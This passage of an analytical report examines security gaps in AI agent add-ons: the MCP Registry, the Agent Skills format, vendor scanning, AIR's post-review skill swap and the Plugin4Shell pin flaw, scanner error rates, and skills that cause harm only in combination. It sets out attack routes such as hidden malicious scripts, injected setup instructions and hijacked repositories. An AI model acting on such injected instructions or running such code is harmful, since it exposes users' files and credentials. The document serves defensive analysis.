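### Why the maintainers do not scan

The maintainers explain their reasons in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Design Principles*. They wanted the registry to be neutral between vendors, with no ranking, curation or quality judgments. They also wanted it to need little upkeep, so they avoided features that require "constant human intervention or moderation". And because npm, PyPI and similar services already store and protect the code, the maintainers saw no need to build another system to do so.

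The staffing argument is plausible. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, first adopted in April 2026, lists four members, three of them maintainers, who hold a half-hour working session each week. None of the four works for Anthropic or GitHub, whose former representatives now have emeritus status. Meeting notes show that the maintainers asked in October 2025 whether the foundation might pay for on-call staff (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A group of this size could not review thousands of servers by hand. But the registry's documentation names Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft among its backers, which could afford more reviewers or automated scanning.

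Neutrality is a good reason not to rank servers, particularly when companies that help run the registry also publish their own. It is a weaker objection to running the same automated scan on every entry and publishing the results, but the maintainers would still have to choose a scanner and deal with publishers who disputed its findings, which would take up the time they are trying to save.

The case for relying on package hosts to check code is strongest for ordinary packages, where a second malware scan might add little to npm's. It does not cover remote servers that have no public package, or tool descriptions written to mislead a model.

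The project also acknowledged a commercial consideration, saying in its launch announcement that it was important "not to take away from existing registries" that companies and the community had built. The two leads of the registry group work for PulseMCP and Stacklok. Stacklok runs the curated registry described above, and *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) lists PulseMCP's catalogue among the main MCP registries. Leaving checks to marketplaces gives such companies something to compete on. The leads also know from their own work what a marketplace can do, and nothing in the public record suggests that they rejected scanning to protect their employers.

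The maintainers originally postponed scanning rather than ruling it out. Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP, one of the two leads, told the community in May 2025 that the project was "starting off" by delegating concerns about source code to package registries. He put off code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until after the first version. The charter's mission is for people to be able to "install servers with confidence", but none of its seven work items is about scanning. They include monitoring uptime, sorting reported issues and persuading the developers of popular servers to join.

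The registry was still in preview in late November 2026, more than fourteen months after its launch, and its documentation warned that the maintainers might reset its data. The charter describes general availability of the first full version of the registry's interface as an idea without a target date. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* still advised consumers to assume minimal-to-no moderation.

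## Agent Skills: a file format with scripts and no rule for running them

A user can also give an agent the PDF reader without MCP or its registry, by copying it onto their computer or uploading it to a service as a skill. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published their format, Agent Skills, as an open standard that December. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms supported the format and authors had published a million skills, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). The format has a standard folder for scripts but no rule on how an agent should run them. Each service that stores a skill, and each host that loads it, decides whether and how to check and contain the code.

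### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md, which has a short header of settings followed by instructions in ordinary language. The header must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. It can also include a licence, notes on the software the skill needs, free-form metadata and a list of tools. A skill can also have folders for scripts, reference documents and templates. In the PDF reader's case, the instructions might be for the model to run a bundled Python script on each file and summarise the output.

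The specification has agents load skills in three stages, and scripts are among the files an agent may need in the last stage. Loading in stages keeps the model's input short, but it also means a skill's code may first run long after installation. *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, by grith, a company that sells software for restricting agents, gives an example in which a developer inspects a skill on Monday and the developer's agent first activates it on Thursday, during a seemingly unrelated task.

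The model may never see the code either. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that an agent that runs a bundled script receives only the script's output. If the PDF reader's script copied the tax records and then returned a normal summary, the model would have no sign that anything was wrong.

A skill with no scripts folder can still run third-party code. The standard's documentation, which includes Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, shows skill authors how instructions can call tools that download a package and run it immediately. It recommends naming an exact version so that the command behaves the same over time.

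### The allowed-tools field

The optional allowed-tools field is the closest thing in the format to a permission system. It lists tools that are "pre-approved to run", such as file reading or a particular command-line program. According to the specification, the field is experimental and support for it may vary between agents.

Red Hat (2026) recommends pressing for wider support for a skill's list of pre-approved tools, because limiting an agent's tools would reduce the damage from prompt injection. This assumes that the agent can use only the listed tools, but the specification has no rule for tools missing from the list. "Pre-approved" can also mean that the host skips its usual approval prompt for the listed tools, in which case the skill's author decides which prompts the user won't see.

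Even a strict limit on tools would be coarse. grith objects that permission to read files does not specify which files, and that the field cannot restrict the network addresses or passwords a tool may use, or the other programs it may start. If the PDF reader needs Python, its author can list Python but cannot use the field to limit the script to one folder of contracts.

Anthropic's own products handle the field differently. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies it when authorising tools, but the company's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, does not read it. In an application built on that library, a skill gets whatever tools the application grants. A user therefore can't rely on the list without knowing which software will load the skill.

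### What the guide advises on trust and isolation

The specification does not require isolation or include a test of whether a skill is trustworthy. It recommends that scripts document their dependencies, give helpful error messages and handle unusual cases. The project's validation tool checks the header's format and whether the naming rules are followed.

The Agent Skills guide for developers of hosts, which it calls clients, gives only advice about trust. Because a code repository may contain skills, the guide suggests that developers "consider" loading these only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. In existing hosts, a project's skill overrides a user's skill of the same name, so without the trust check, a newly downloaded repository could replace a skill the user already relies on. When one skill overrides another, the guide recommends only logging a warning.

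The guide says a host can ask for consent when the model activates a skill. A host that controls file access should let the model read skill folders without confirmation, because a dialog for every bundled file would interrupt the work. The guide's steps cover finding skills, parsing them, presenting them to the model, activating them and keeping their instructions in the conversation. It has no step for running a skill's scripts, which is much more dangerous than reading them.

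The project tells authors that scripts must not prompt for input, since an agent usually can't respond in the middle of a command. It suggests that they consider a confirmation setting for destructive or dangerous operations instead. But the model supplies that setting when it writes the command, so the user can approve or refuse the operation only if the host asks separately.

Leaving enforcement to hosts makes sense for two reasons. Some hosts run on a user's laptop and others in a server container that cannot reach the user's files, so a single isolation rule for both would be hard to write. A file format, like the MCP specification, also cannot confine a process. But neither reason explains why skill authors have no common way to declare what a script needs.

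grith proposes a manifest for this purpose, listing the folders, programs, network addresses and credentials a skill requests. The host would grant no more than its operator allows and refuse anything undeclared. For the PDF reader, the manifest could request one readable folder and no network access. grith has a commercial interest in the proposal, but it is open about the limits. Its own product cannot yet tell which skill caused an action, and it cites a research system called SkillGuard in which manifests and access controls reduced successful attacks without eliminating them.

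A signature can show who published the PDF reader and that nobody has altered it since, but an author who put the malicious code in it could sign it too. In March 2026 Red Hat was not aware of any widely known initiative to sign skills. In September the developer Jeff Dickey introduced packslip, which attaches a signed record to a release.

### What Anthropic scans

Suppose a law firm uploads the PDF skill to Anthropic so that all its staff can use it. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes an automatic check in which Claude reviews a third-party skill for signs of malicious behaviour, usually within about two minutes. Anthropic blocks a skill that fails. If a skill gets a warning, users can still use it after acknowledging a caution notice. The organisation's owners, and members with the right permission, can overrule some results.

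The check is available only on Enterprise plans. It is on by default for organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026, and owners of other Enterprise organisations can turn it on. Anthropic's administrator guide, *Skills for enterprise*, still describes scanning as something an organisation turns on. The table combines the coverage described in both documents.

| How the skill arrives | Scanned? |
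|---|---|
| A member uploads or edits a third-party skill in Claude or Claude Cowork on an Enterprise plan | Yes, if scanning is on |
| A member uploads it inside a plugin on an Enterprise plan | Yes, if scanning is on |
| The organisation already had the skill when scanning was off | No |
| A user creates the skill with Claude | No |
| A connected MCP server supplies the skill | No |
| The organisation manages its own encryption keys, or uses zero data retention or a configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | No |
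| A developer uploads the skill through the Claude API or the Claude Console | No |
| A member uploads the skill on a plan other than Enterprise | No |

An organisation with custom roles can also choose which roles the scan applies to. The scan runs at upload, so it would not examine a skill folder that reaches a developer's laptop inside a code repository.

Anthropic says it excludes skills made with Claude because they rely on the model's built-in safeguards, and skills from an MCP server because they follow the same trust model as that server's other tools. It gives no reason for excluding organisations with special data rules, but the scan may conflict with those rules because it processes a copy of the skill and keeps the result. This exclusion matters to the law firm, which might well have chosen zero data retention to protect its clients' documents.

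Anthropic also doesn't explain why it does not scan skills that arrive through the API. It may rely on containing them instead. Li and colleagues note that a skill runs in a sandbox on the Claude API but can run with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code. The sandbox would keep a malicious PDF reader away from the firm's computers, but the script could still misuse any contract the firm's application sent to it.

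For API uploads, Anthropic tells customers to rely on a review checklist and to pin each skill to a specific version. The checklist includes reading every file, running the scripts in a sandbox, and checking for network access and for instructions that would hide actions from users. If a request names no version, it gets the latest one, so anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what the customer's working agents run.

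A large company can probably carry out these reviews, but Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) argues that a small one often cannot. Anthropic's Team plan serves groups of 2 to 150 people and includes the marketplace for skills and plugins, while Enterprise requires at least 20 seats. Team administrators can see the names of skills their colleagues create, but not the files they would need to review. Novaknown contrasts this with Microsoft's Visual Studio Code marketplace, which scans every extension for free.

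The comparison makes it hard to argue that scanning is feasible only for large customers. Enterprise customers do not get complete protection either, as Novaknown acknowledges. Anthropic warns that passing the scan does not guarantee a skill is safe, and that the scan will not catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious. For example, a PDF reader that accidentally overwrites signed contracts could pass.

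### Who supplies the script runner

A developer can also use a framework to load the PDF skill into their own agent. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer has to supply a script runner, the function that executes a skill's scripts. The Python version reports an error if a skill contains scripts and the developer has supplied no runner. This is a sensible default because nobody can switch on script execution by accident.

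The easiest way to get past the error is to use Microsoft's demonstration runner, which has no sandbox. The Python sample is only a few lines long, and its only safeguard is a 30-second time limit. In C#, the developer passes a ready-made runner as an extra argument. Microsoft advises adding a sandbox, but developers have to choose and configure it, so the insecure version takes much less work.

Microsoft also offers a setting that pauses the agent for approval before every script. Its Python example displays the script's name and arguments, then approves the request automatically, leaving the developer to build a real prompt. The user would see a name and some settings but not the code, as with the installation prompt for a local MCP server.

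In LangChain's Deep Agents, the storage backend determines whether an agent can execute code. A backend that only stores files lets the agent read the PDF skill's script but not run it. This protects a developer who needs only the skill's written advice. If the skill depends on its script, the developer has to choose a backend that can execute code, and the protection depends on where that backend runs the code.

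In Hugging Face's smolagents framework, the model writes its actions as Python code. The local executor restricts what that code can import, but Hugging Face warns developers in its documentation not to treat the executor as a security sandbox, because even permitted modules can be used to do damage. The company directs developers who need isolation to containers and remote sandboxes.

Framework makers have a reasonable case for leaving this choice open, because the same framework may run on a student's laptop or in a bank's data centre, and the bank probably has its own isolation system. But as the security non-profit OWASP notes, a skill runs with the full permissions of the agent that loads it. So if the developer keeps the demonstration runner, the PDF reader gets all the permissions of the finished application.

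### Which problems need a change to the standard

Li and colleagues describe the missing contract using two sets. *A* contains every action the agent can take, such as reading files, contacting servers and starting programs. *D* contains the actions declared in a skill's description and optional fields. The actions in *A* but not in *D* are those the skill could take without declaring them. For the PDF reader on an unprotected laptop, *D* might contain only the action of reading contracts, while *A* also includes sending the user's tax records to a stranger.

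A host can make *A* smaller with a sandbox, whatever the standard requires. But because the standard doesn't require *D* to be complete, users and auditing tools can't tell whether the sandbox is restrictive enough. A skill that publishes a website may need network access while one that reads PDFs may not, and the host has no reliable declaration it can use to tell them apart.

The paper compares skills with MCP and with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Plugins ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations on a declared list, and went through review before publication. Li and colleagues rate plugins as protected on all four properties that the design determines, and skills as exposed on all four. These ratings are the researchers' judgments and do not measure how often attacks succeed. The researchers also acknowledge that the stricter design contributed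 to plugins' low adoption, because plugins required programming expertise and could not express complex procedures.

The paper uses this analysis to list nineteen threats in seven categories, from malicious packages to skills that alter an agent's lasting instructions. It records whether each threat comes from the specification, from choices left to hosts, or from the way people distribute skills. It separately marks threats that follow from the design but that no one has observed. Attackers have already published malicious skills in open marketplaces.

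Li and colleagues conclude that incremental measures alone cannot fix the most severe threats, which they trace to three properties of the framework. The conclusion is convincing for one of these, the lack of a binding declaration. A single host could create its own permission manifest, but skill authors would have little reason to fill it in if the other platforms ignored it.

Another problem is that instructions and data are mixed, since the model reads both as text. A change to the file format might help a host label the two, but the PDF's contents would still enter the model's input, and the model might still follow an instruction it finds there.

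The third is that one approval gives a skill lasting authority, even after its content changes. The paper attributes both this and the high authority of a skill's instructions over the model to the specification. But the specification has no approval procedure and does not assign instructions a level of authority. The guide for hosts lets developers present skills in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or in a tool's description, and the full text may arrive as the result of a tool call. Hosts can therefore improve on this without waiting for the standard to change. Anthropic already does so in part. When an administrator overrules a scan, the decision covers only that version of the skill, and Anthropic scans the next version.

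### The move to the Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic transferred Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026, ten months after giving the same foundation MCP. The donation covered the standard's name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals. The lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP at Anthropic, and Mahesh Murag, who had earlier described an agent that installs servers from the MCP Registry. Angie Jones wrote on the foundation's blog that a steering committee from several companies would guide the project.

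The format did not gain a rule for running scripts when it changed owners. Anthropic proposed a roadmap with versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. That description does not mention the makers of hosts, who decide how a script runs, but the guidance could still cover them because the maintainers have not settled the roadmap.

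Versioned releases may matter more for security than they appear to. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation*, noted that the specification had no version number when it moved to the Linux Foundation. If the maintainers later required hosts to enforce a permission manifest, users would need to know whether their product supported the version with that rule. The programmer Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" when Anthropic first published it, citing its metadata and allowed-tools fields as examples.

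The foundation accepted OpenSandbox, a project for containing code, on the same day. The Chinese technology company Alibaba contributed the project, which provides isolated environments for agents and a common interface for starting and controlling those environments. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) presents the two projects as separate layers, with Agent Skills covering how agents gain abilities and OpenSandbox covering where they run safely. A host can support Agent Skills without using OpenSandbox or any other sandbox.

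## Reviewed plugins that changed after the review

A marketplace reviews a skill or plugin as it is on a given day. An agent may install it weeks later, after the author or someone who has taken over the author's account has changed it. The security company AIR demonstrated this problem twice in 2026. In June it got a skill past several scanners even though the skill depended on a web page that AIR could rewrite at any time. In September it disclosed that four coding agents could install a different version of a plugin from the one a marketplace had approved.

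### AIR's test skill

On 22 June 2026, AIR's researchers published an account of a skill they had built to generate landing pages for brands. The skill told the agent to follow setup instructions on an outside web page. The page's address looked like that of a Google design tool's documentation, but AIR controlled the page and changed it after the skill had passed its checks. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe.

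The new instructions were designed to be harmless and collected only the user's email address. AIR says they reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. *Plugin4Shell*, which AIR published three months later, says the company "seized control of over 26,000 agents". That is a stronger claim than having collected email addresses, although a criminal could have used the same route to do much worse.

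The figure comes from AIR itself. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) looked for independent evidence and found the proposal to add the skill to a public GitHub collection, the review of that proposal, and the skill file, which was still online in September. This evidence shows that the skill passed a review, but not how many agents loaded it.

Hoppe argues that the usual scanners could not have caught the attack, because an honest author writing a skill for new software would give almost the same instructions. The argument is convincing for a scanner that reads only the skill's files. A scanner could also read the linked page, but it would check only what the page contained that day. Anthropic's scan, which runs when someone uploads a skill, has the same limit. A marketplace could refuse every skill that takes setup instructions from an outside page, but that would turn away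 many honest authors. The host is running when the agent reads the page, so it can restrict what the agent does next.

### Hijacked repositories and pinning

Attackers can also take over a skill that people already use. A marketplace entry often points to a repository that the author controls, so whoever gains control of the repository can change the skill without submitting anything to the marketplace. AIR reports that repository takeovers affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents. AIR does not say in its September summary who took over the repositories or how it counted the agents.

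The usual protection is pinning, which fixes a plugin to the exact version that was reviewed. Most plugin authors keep their code in Git, which records each saved version, or commit, and gives it a 40-character hash. The marketplace lists the hash of the version it reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. If a new owner of the repository later adds malicious code, it doesn't affect anyone who uses the pin.

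Pinning would not have stopped AIR's June skill. The reviewed file stayed the same throughout, and a pin does not cover an outside page.

### Plugin4Shell

In May 2026, AIR found that pins could fail even for the files they were meant to cover. It disclosed the flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, on 17 September. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin from Git but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make them install other code that still appeared to be the pinned version.

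Suppose a law firm reviews the PDF reader plugin and pins the version it approved. A thief then steals the plugin author's account and prepares a version that copies tax records. An affected agent could install the thief's version and report that it had installed the approved one. AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the agent can do this without any action by the user.

According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the repair takes one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ.

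Some of AIR's other claims go too far. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but OX Security had described weaknesses in MCP's supply chain five months earlier. AIR also says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. An attacker could reach only agents with a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled, and AIR does not say how many there were. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and says customers who used them were not affected.

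### What the four vendors did

AIR notified all four vendors in June. The table takes the September status from Constantin's report, and the timeline and the check of vendors' public pages from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
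| Codex | OpenAI listed the new check in its public changelog, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft's public changelog had no entry for such a check | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not repair the program | Google is retiring it and moved consumer users to another product in June |

Anthropic and OpenAI treated the missing check as a defect in their own products. By contrast, Anthropic reportedly defended MCP's launch mechanism to OX as intended behaviour. The cases differ because MCP came with no promise to restrict the launch command, whereas a pin's only purpose is to guarantee a particular version. According to Digital Matters, GitHub had even written this guarantee into its documentation for Copilot's command-line tool, which describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes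 in the repository's branches.

Anthropic said little publicly about its repair. The notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes, and Digital Matters found that none mentions the check. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid drawing attackers' attention to the flaw while the other agents still had it. But companies that use release notes to decide how urgently to update had no sign that this version mattered. On 18 September, the day after AIR's disclosure, the flaw still had no CVE number, and none of the four vendors had published a security advisory.

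Google's decision leaves people who keep using Gemini CLI at risk, and they may not know that pins no longer protect them. Retiring a product is a normal way to stop maintaining it, but existing copies still run.

### Who relied on whom

The marketplace relied on the pin to ensure that users installed the version it had reviewed. The agent relied on Git to deliver that version, and the user relied on both the marketplace and the agent. Git handled the request according to its rules, but those rules did not guarantee delivery of the pinned version, which the agents' makers had expected.

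AIR argues that a marketplace could not fully fix the flaw, because the agent turns the pin into installed files on the user's computer, where the marketplace can't see what arrives. The marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting only plugins stored with certain code hosts, which in practice would mean GitHub. But it would have to ban hosts that the agents officially support, and Gemini CLI would still be vulnerable.

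AIR is right that the check belongs in the agent. A marketplace could probably also have protected its own users by storing a copy of each reviewed plugin in a repository that only the marketplace controls. It would then have to host the code, respect each licence and copy every update, which is a different business from running a catalogue.

The user had the least chance of noticing that a plugin had changed. A company that reviewed and pinned its plugins had followed the recommended practice, and the agent reported that the practice had worked.

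The plugins affected by such a flaw may soon reach more products. In August, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS and others published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard for packaging skills and MCP servers together. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explains that developers can now build a plugin once for all compatible agents. However, each agent's maker still has to write its own check of the pin.

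### How many skills are malicious?

Attackers were publishing malicious skills before AIR's first test. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) credits the OpenSourceMalware team with documenting the first coordinated campaign, in February 2026, which used more than 30 skills. Its targets included users of Claude Code and of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) describes a campaign from the same month, ClawHavoc, in which attackers spread hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The two counts may overlap.

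Estimates of the overall share of skills that are malicious vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. Yang's team reviewed those 157 again and judged only 95 malicious, 34 harmless, and 28 either risky without bad intent or impossible to classify. Duplicates can also inflate a count, as in another collection of 703 malicious skills that shrank to 193 when the researchers removed them.

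Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports a much higher figure, with at least one critical security issue in 534 skills, or 13.4% of those it examined. That count can include skills with honest mistakes as well as malicious ones. Snyk, which sells security software, also manually confirmed at least eight malicious skills that users could still install from ClawHub when it published its findings.

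VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, added support for OpenClaw skills in February. According to VirusTotal (2026), a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the whole skill and summarises what it does, ignoring its author's claims. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on a sample of 35,878 skills, malicious or not, that people had submitted. The sample may be skewed, because people may be more likely to submit skills they already suspect.

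Zenity Labs found a credential-theft campaign on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and added malicious code later. They exploited the same gap that AIR had demonstrated, but their aim was theft. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though the number of victims may be much smaller. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but people who had installed them still had to delete their copies.

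### What scanners miss and wrongly flag

Most of the large marketplaces rely on automatic scanners, because nobody could read every submission. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, some from public marketplaces and others from collections that researchers had built for testing. Four of the scanners can run on fixed patterns alone, and four can use a language model. The table gives each scanner's results in its most accurate set-up.

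| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter (community project), with a language model | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with a language model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with a language model | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with a language model | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security (community project), fixed rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
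| ClawHub's own scanner, fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |

ClawHub runs the NVIDIA and Tencent scanners in addition to its own rules. The marketplaces SkillsMP and skills.rest use no scanner and, like the MCP Registry, leave the checking to others. SkillsMP lists more than four million skill files.

Because malicious skills are rare, even a 6% error rate would make most of a scanner's alarms false. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, roughly the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The most accurate scanner in the table would catch about 149 and miss 11. It would also block about 6,300 harmless skills, more than 40 for every malicious one it caught. The true share of malicious skills may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher before most of the alarms were correct.

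Yang and colleagues collected reports on more than 83,000 ClawHub skills and found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them. Users who see such a warning on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore it.

In a small test by the company Workloft, described in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The tool reported 276 findings rated high or critical. Alfred and Bob read every one and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate warnings, for example about old skills with instructions to read a file of credentials. The other 269 were false alarms, some of them about security tools that contained the patterns they were built to block.

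Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills of their own. A rule that blocked every item with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them, but it would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. SkillSpector's default threshold would have let four of the malicious skills through. Alfred and Bob therefore treat a block as a reason for a person to review the item, not as a final decision. Manual review works for a company with about a hundred items, but not for a marketplace with tens of thousands.

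Many false alarms occur because harmless and malicious skills do similar things. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 36% of the wrong findings concerned access to credentials or local files. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent an access key to the company that had issued the key, which is how the skill logs in. A scanner can't classify an action reliably without information about its purpose, which only the skill's author provides.

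In tests of Tencent's scanner, the language model had detected the threat in 324 of the 412 missed skills but then classified it as harmless or outside its task. The same happened in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses. Rewriting skill-vetter's instructions improved its average accuracy in eight of nine settings, so some of these errors take fairly little work to correct.

Two scanners can also fail in opposite ways. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) compared harmful and harmless versions of the same skills. Cisco's scanner caught every version that stole data, but accepted half of those that made destructive changes and all of those that disabled a safeguard. SkillSpector missed only one version that disabled a safeguard, but withheld 47.2% to 87.5% of the harmless versions in four categories. When a marketplace chooses a scanner, it therefore decides which harms its users will face, and users who see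 a "clean" label usually don't know what it chose.

### Skills that are harmful only together

Even a perfect scanner of single skills would miss risks that arise when an agent uses several together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) points out that the agent gains the combined abilities of every skill it has installed. For example, a PDF reader may read files but have no network access, while another skill can send email but has no reason to open files. With both installed, the agent can send a contract to a stranger, even though a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with either skill. According to *Scan Before You Install* (2026), prompt injection can set off such a chain without any change to either skill.

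Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, studied a deliberate form of this problem, in which an attacker spreads one harmful aim over several skills. They altered real skills from ClawHub and kept a case only if each altered skill passed a scan by itself, the skills together caused harm during an ordinary task, and undoing any one alteration removed the harm. In one example, three skills for reviewing prescriptions each had a change that a developer could defend on medical grounds, but together the changes kept a warning about a severe drug interaction from reaching the doctor.

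The resulting collection had 213 cases, averaging just over three skills each. Scanners that examined one skill at a time passed between 86.6% and 94.3% of the altered skills, only slightly less than the share of originals they passed. The three scanners that examined each set as a whole did little better, passing more than 81% of the altered sets.

The attacks succeeded in 89.4% of runs across three agents and eight language models. Because the researchers kept only cases that had worked while they were building the collection, this rate measures how reliably a working attack carries over to other agents and models, not how often a new attempt would succeed. Zhu and colleagues ran everything in test environments, and acknowledge that they do not know how often attackers get several of their skills installed on the same agent.

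When the study's researchers undid one alteration in a set of three, the success rate fell to between 13% and 18%. Most of the harm therefore depended on all three skills, though none was harmful on its own. An author can answer for one skill and a marketplace can review one, but neither has accepted a duty to examine the combination.

A marketplace could not examine every combination of skills. The 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues found on ClawHub form about 3.6 billion pairs, not counting larger sets, while a user with 20 skills has only 190 pairs. The host has the full list of installed skills, so its maker is much better placed than any marketplace to check combinations, but the tools for doing so are immature. Zhu and colleagues built what they call a proof of concept, a scanner that checks what a set of skills could do together. It lowered the pass rate by more than 30 points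 for attacks in which each skill builds on the one before, but it was less effective when the skills contributed separately.

Plugins could make combinations of skills easier to review. Zhu and colleagues expect an attacker to offer the harmful skills as one vendor's package, which a user installs with a single approval. A marketplace that reviews the whole package can at least examine those skills together. Employers can also limit the combinations. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reported in November that GitHub now lets administrators require Copilot's skills, MCP servers and other additions to arrive through plugins. An employer could then approve a fixed set of plugins and test them together, but the result would hold only if Copilot installed the versions it had tested.

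## Approval prompts and built-in sandboxes in coding agents

An employer that approves a fixed set of plugins still depends on the host to limit what they can do once they run. The maker of a coding agent can do this mainly through approval prompts and sandboxes. An approval prompt asks the user before the agent acts, which leaves the decision, and much of the blame for a bad one, with the user. A sandbox enforces its limits even if nobody is watching. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes using both, so that the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when a task needs to go beyond it.

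Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all offer approval prompts and a built-in sandbox, but the sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers unless the user takes extra steps.

### What the sandboxes cover

The table shows how each agent behaves on the user's own computer, according to its maker's documentation.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default? | What it covers | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
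| Codex | Yes | Commands the agent runs | Outside the sandbox |
| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Shell commands that can work within its limits | Outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code | No | Shell commands and the processes they start | Outside the sandbox |
| GitHub Copilot | No | Shell commands and the processes they start | Inside only if the user configures it |

Codex has the strictest default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the current project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. In Cursor, commands can also reach a built-in list of sites that developers commonly need, and the agent can read files outside the project without asking. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the recommended mode, Auto-review, which became the default in May 2026. In this mode, commands that can't run in the sandbox go to a classifier, a second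 model that allows or blocks each action.

GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* presents the sandbox as something users enable for themselves. The standard policy in GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* is fairly permissive so that the agent can install packages and push code without further setup.

The agents also respond differently when the sandbox fails. Anthropic says that if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has changed a setting. It also runs commands unsandboxed on Windows, except inside a Linux environment called WSL2. Codex refuses to run a command on a Mac if the system cannot enforce the chosen limits, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Refusing is safer because a user who has turned on a sandbox may not notice that it never started.

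Under these defaults, the same code can have very different access depending on how it is packaged. If the malicious PDF reader arrives as a skill and Codex runs its script as a command, the script might be able to read the user's tax records, since the default mainly restricts writing and network access, but it could not send them anywhere without the user's approval. If the same code arrives as a local MCP server, it runs outside the sandbox and can send the records as soon as it starts.

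In a note for the Codex repository, *Update README.md (#2564)*, OpenAI calls the exception intentional because users have configured and trusted their MCP tools, which often need to connect to outside services. A tool that updates a company's issue tracker does need such a connection, but a PDF reader doesn't. Codex always asks for approval before an MCP call that the tool labels as destructive, but a malicious author can leave the label off.

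Local MCP servers can run in a sandbox. Microsoft added this option to Visual Studio Code for Linux and macOS in March 2026, according to a changelog that CoCalc reproduces. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* confirms that the sandbox can cover MCP servers if the user configures it to. Claude Code users can run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox software, which would also confine its MCP servers and plugins. Anthropic says its sandbox software can also wrap a single server. But users have no reason to take these steps unless they know that the built-in sandbox leaves servers out.

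### Trusting a whole folder

A code repository can contain settings that name MCP servers for the agent to start, so coding agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports on tests of this prompt that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026. In Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, and the command-line tools of Cursor and Copilot, the default answer was "yes", and that single answer could also start the servers that came with the project.

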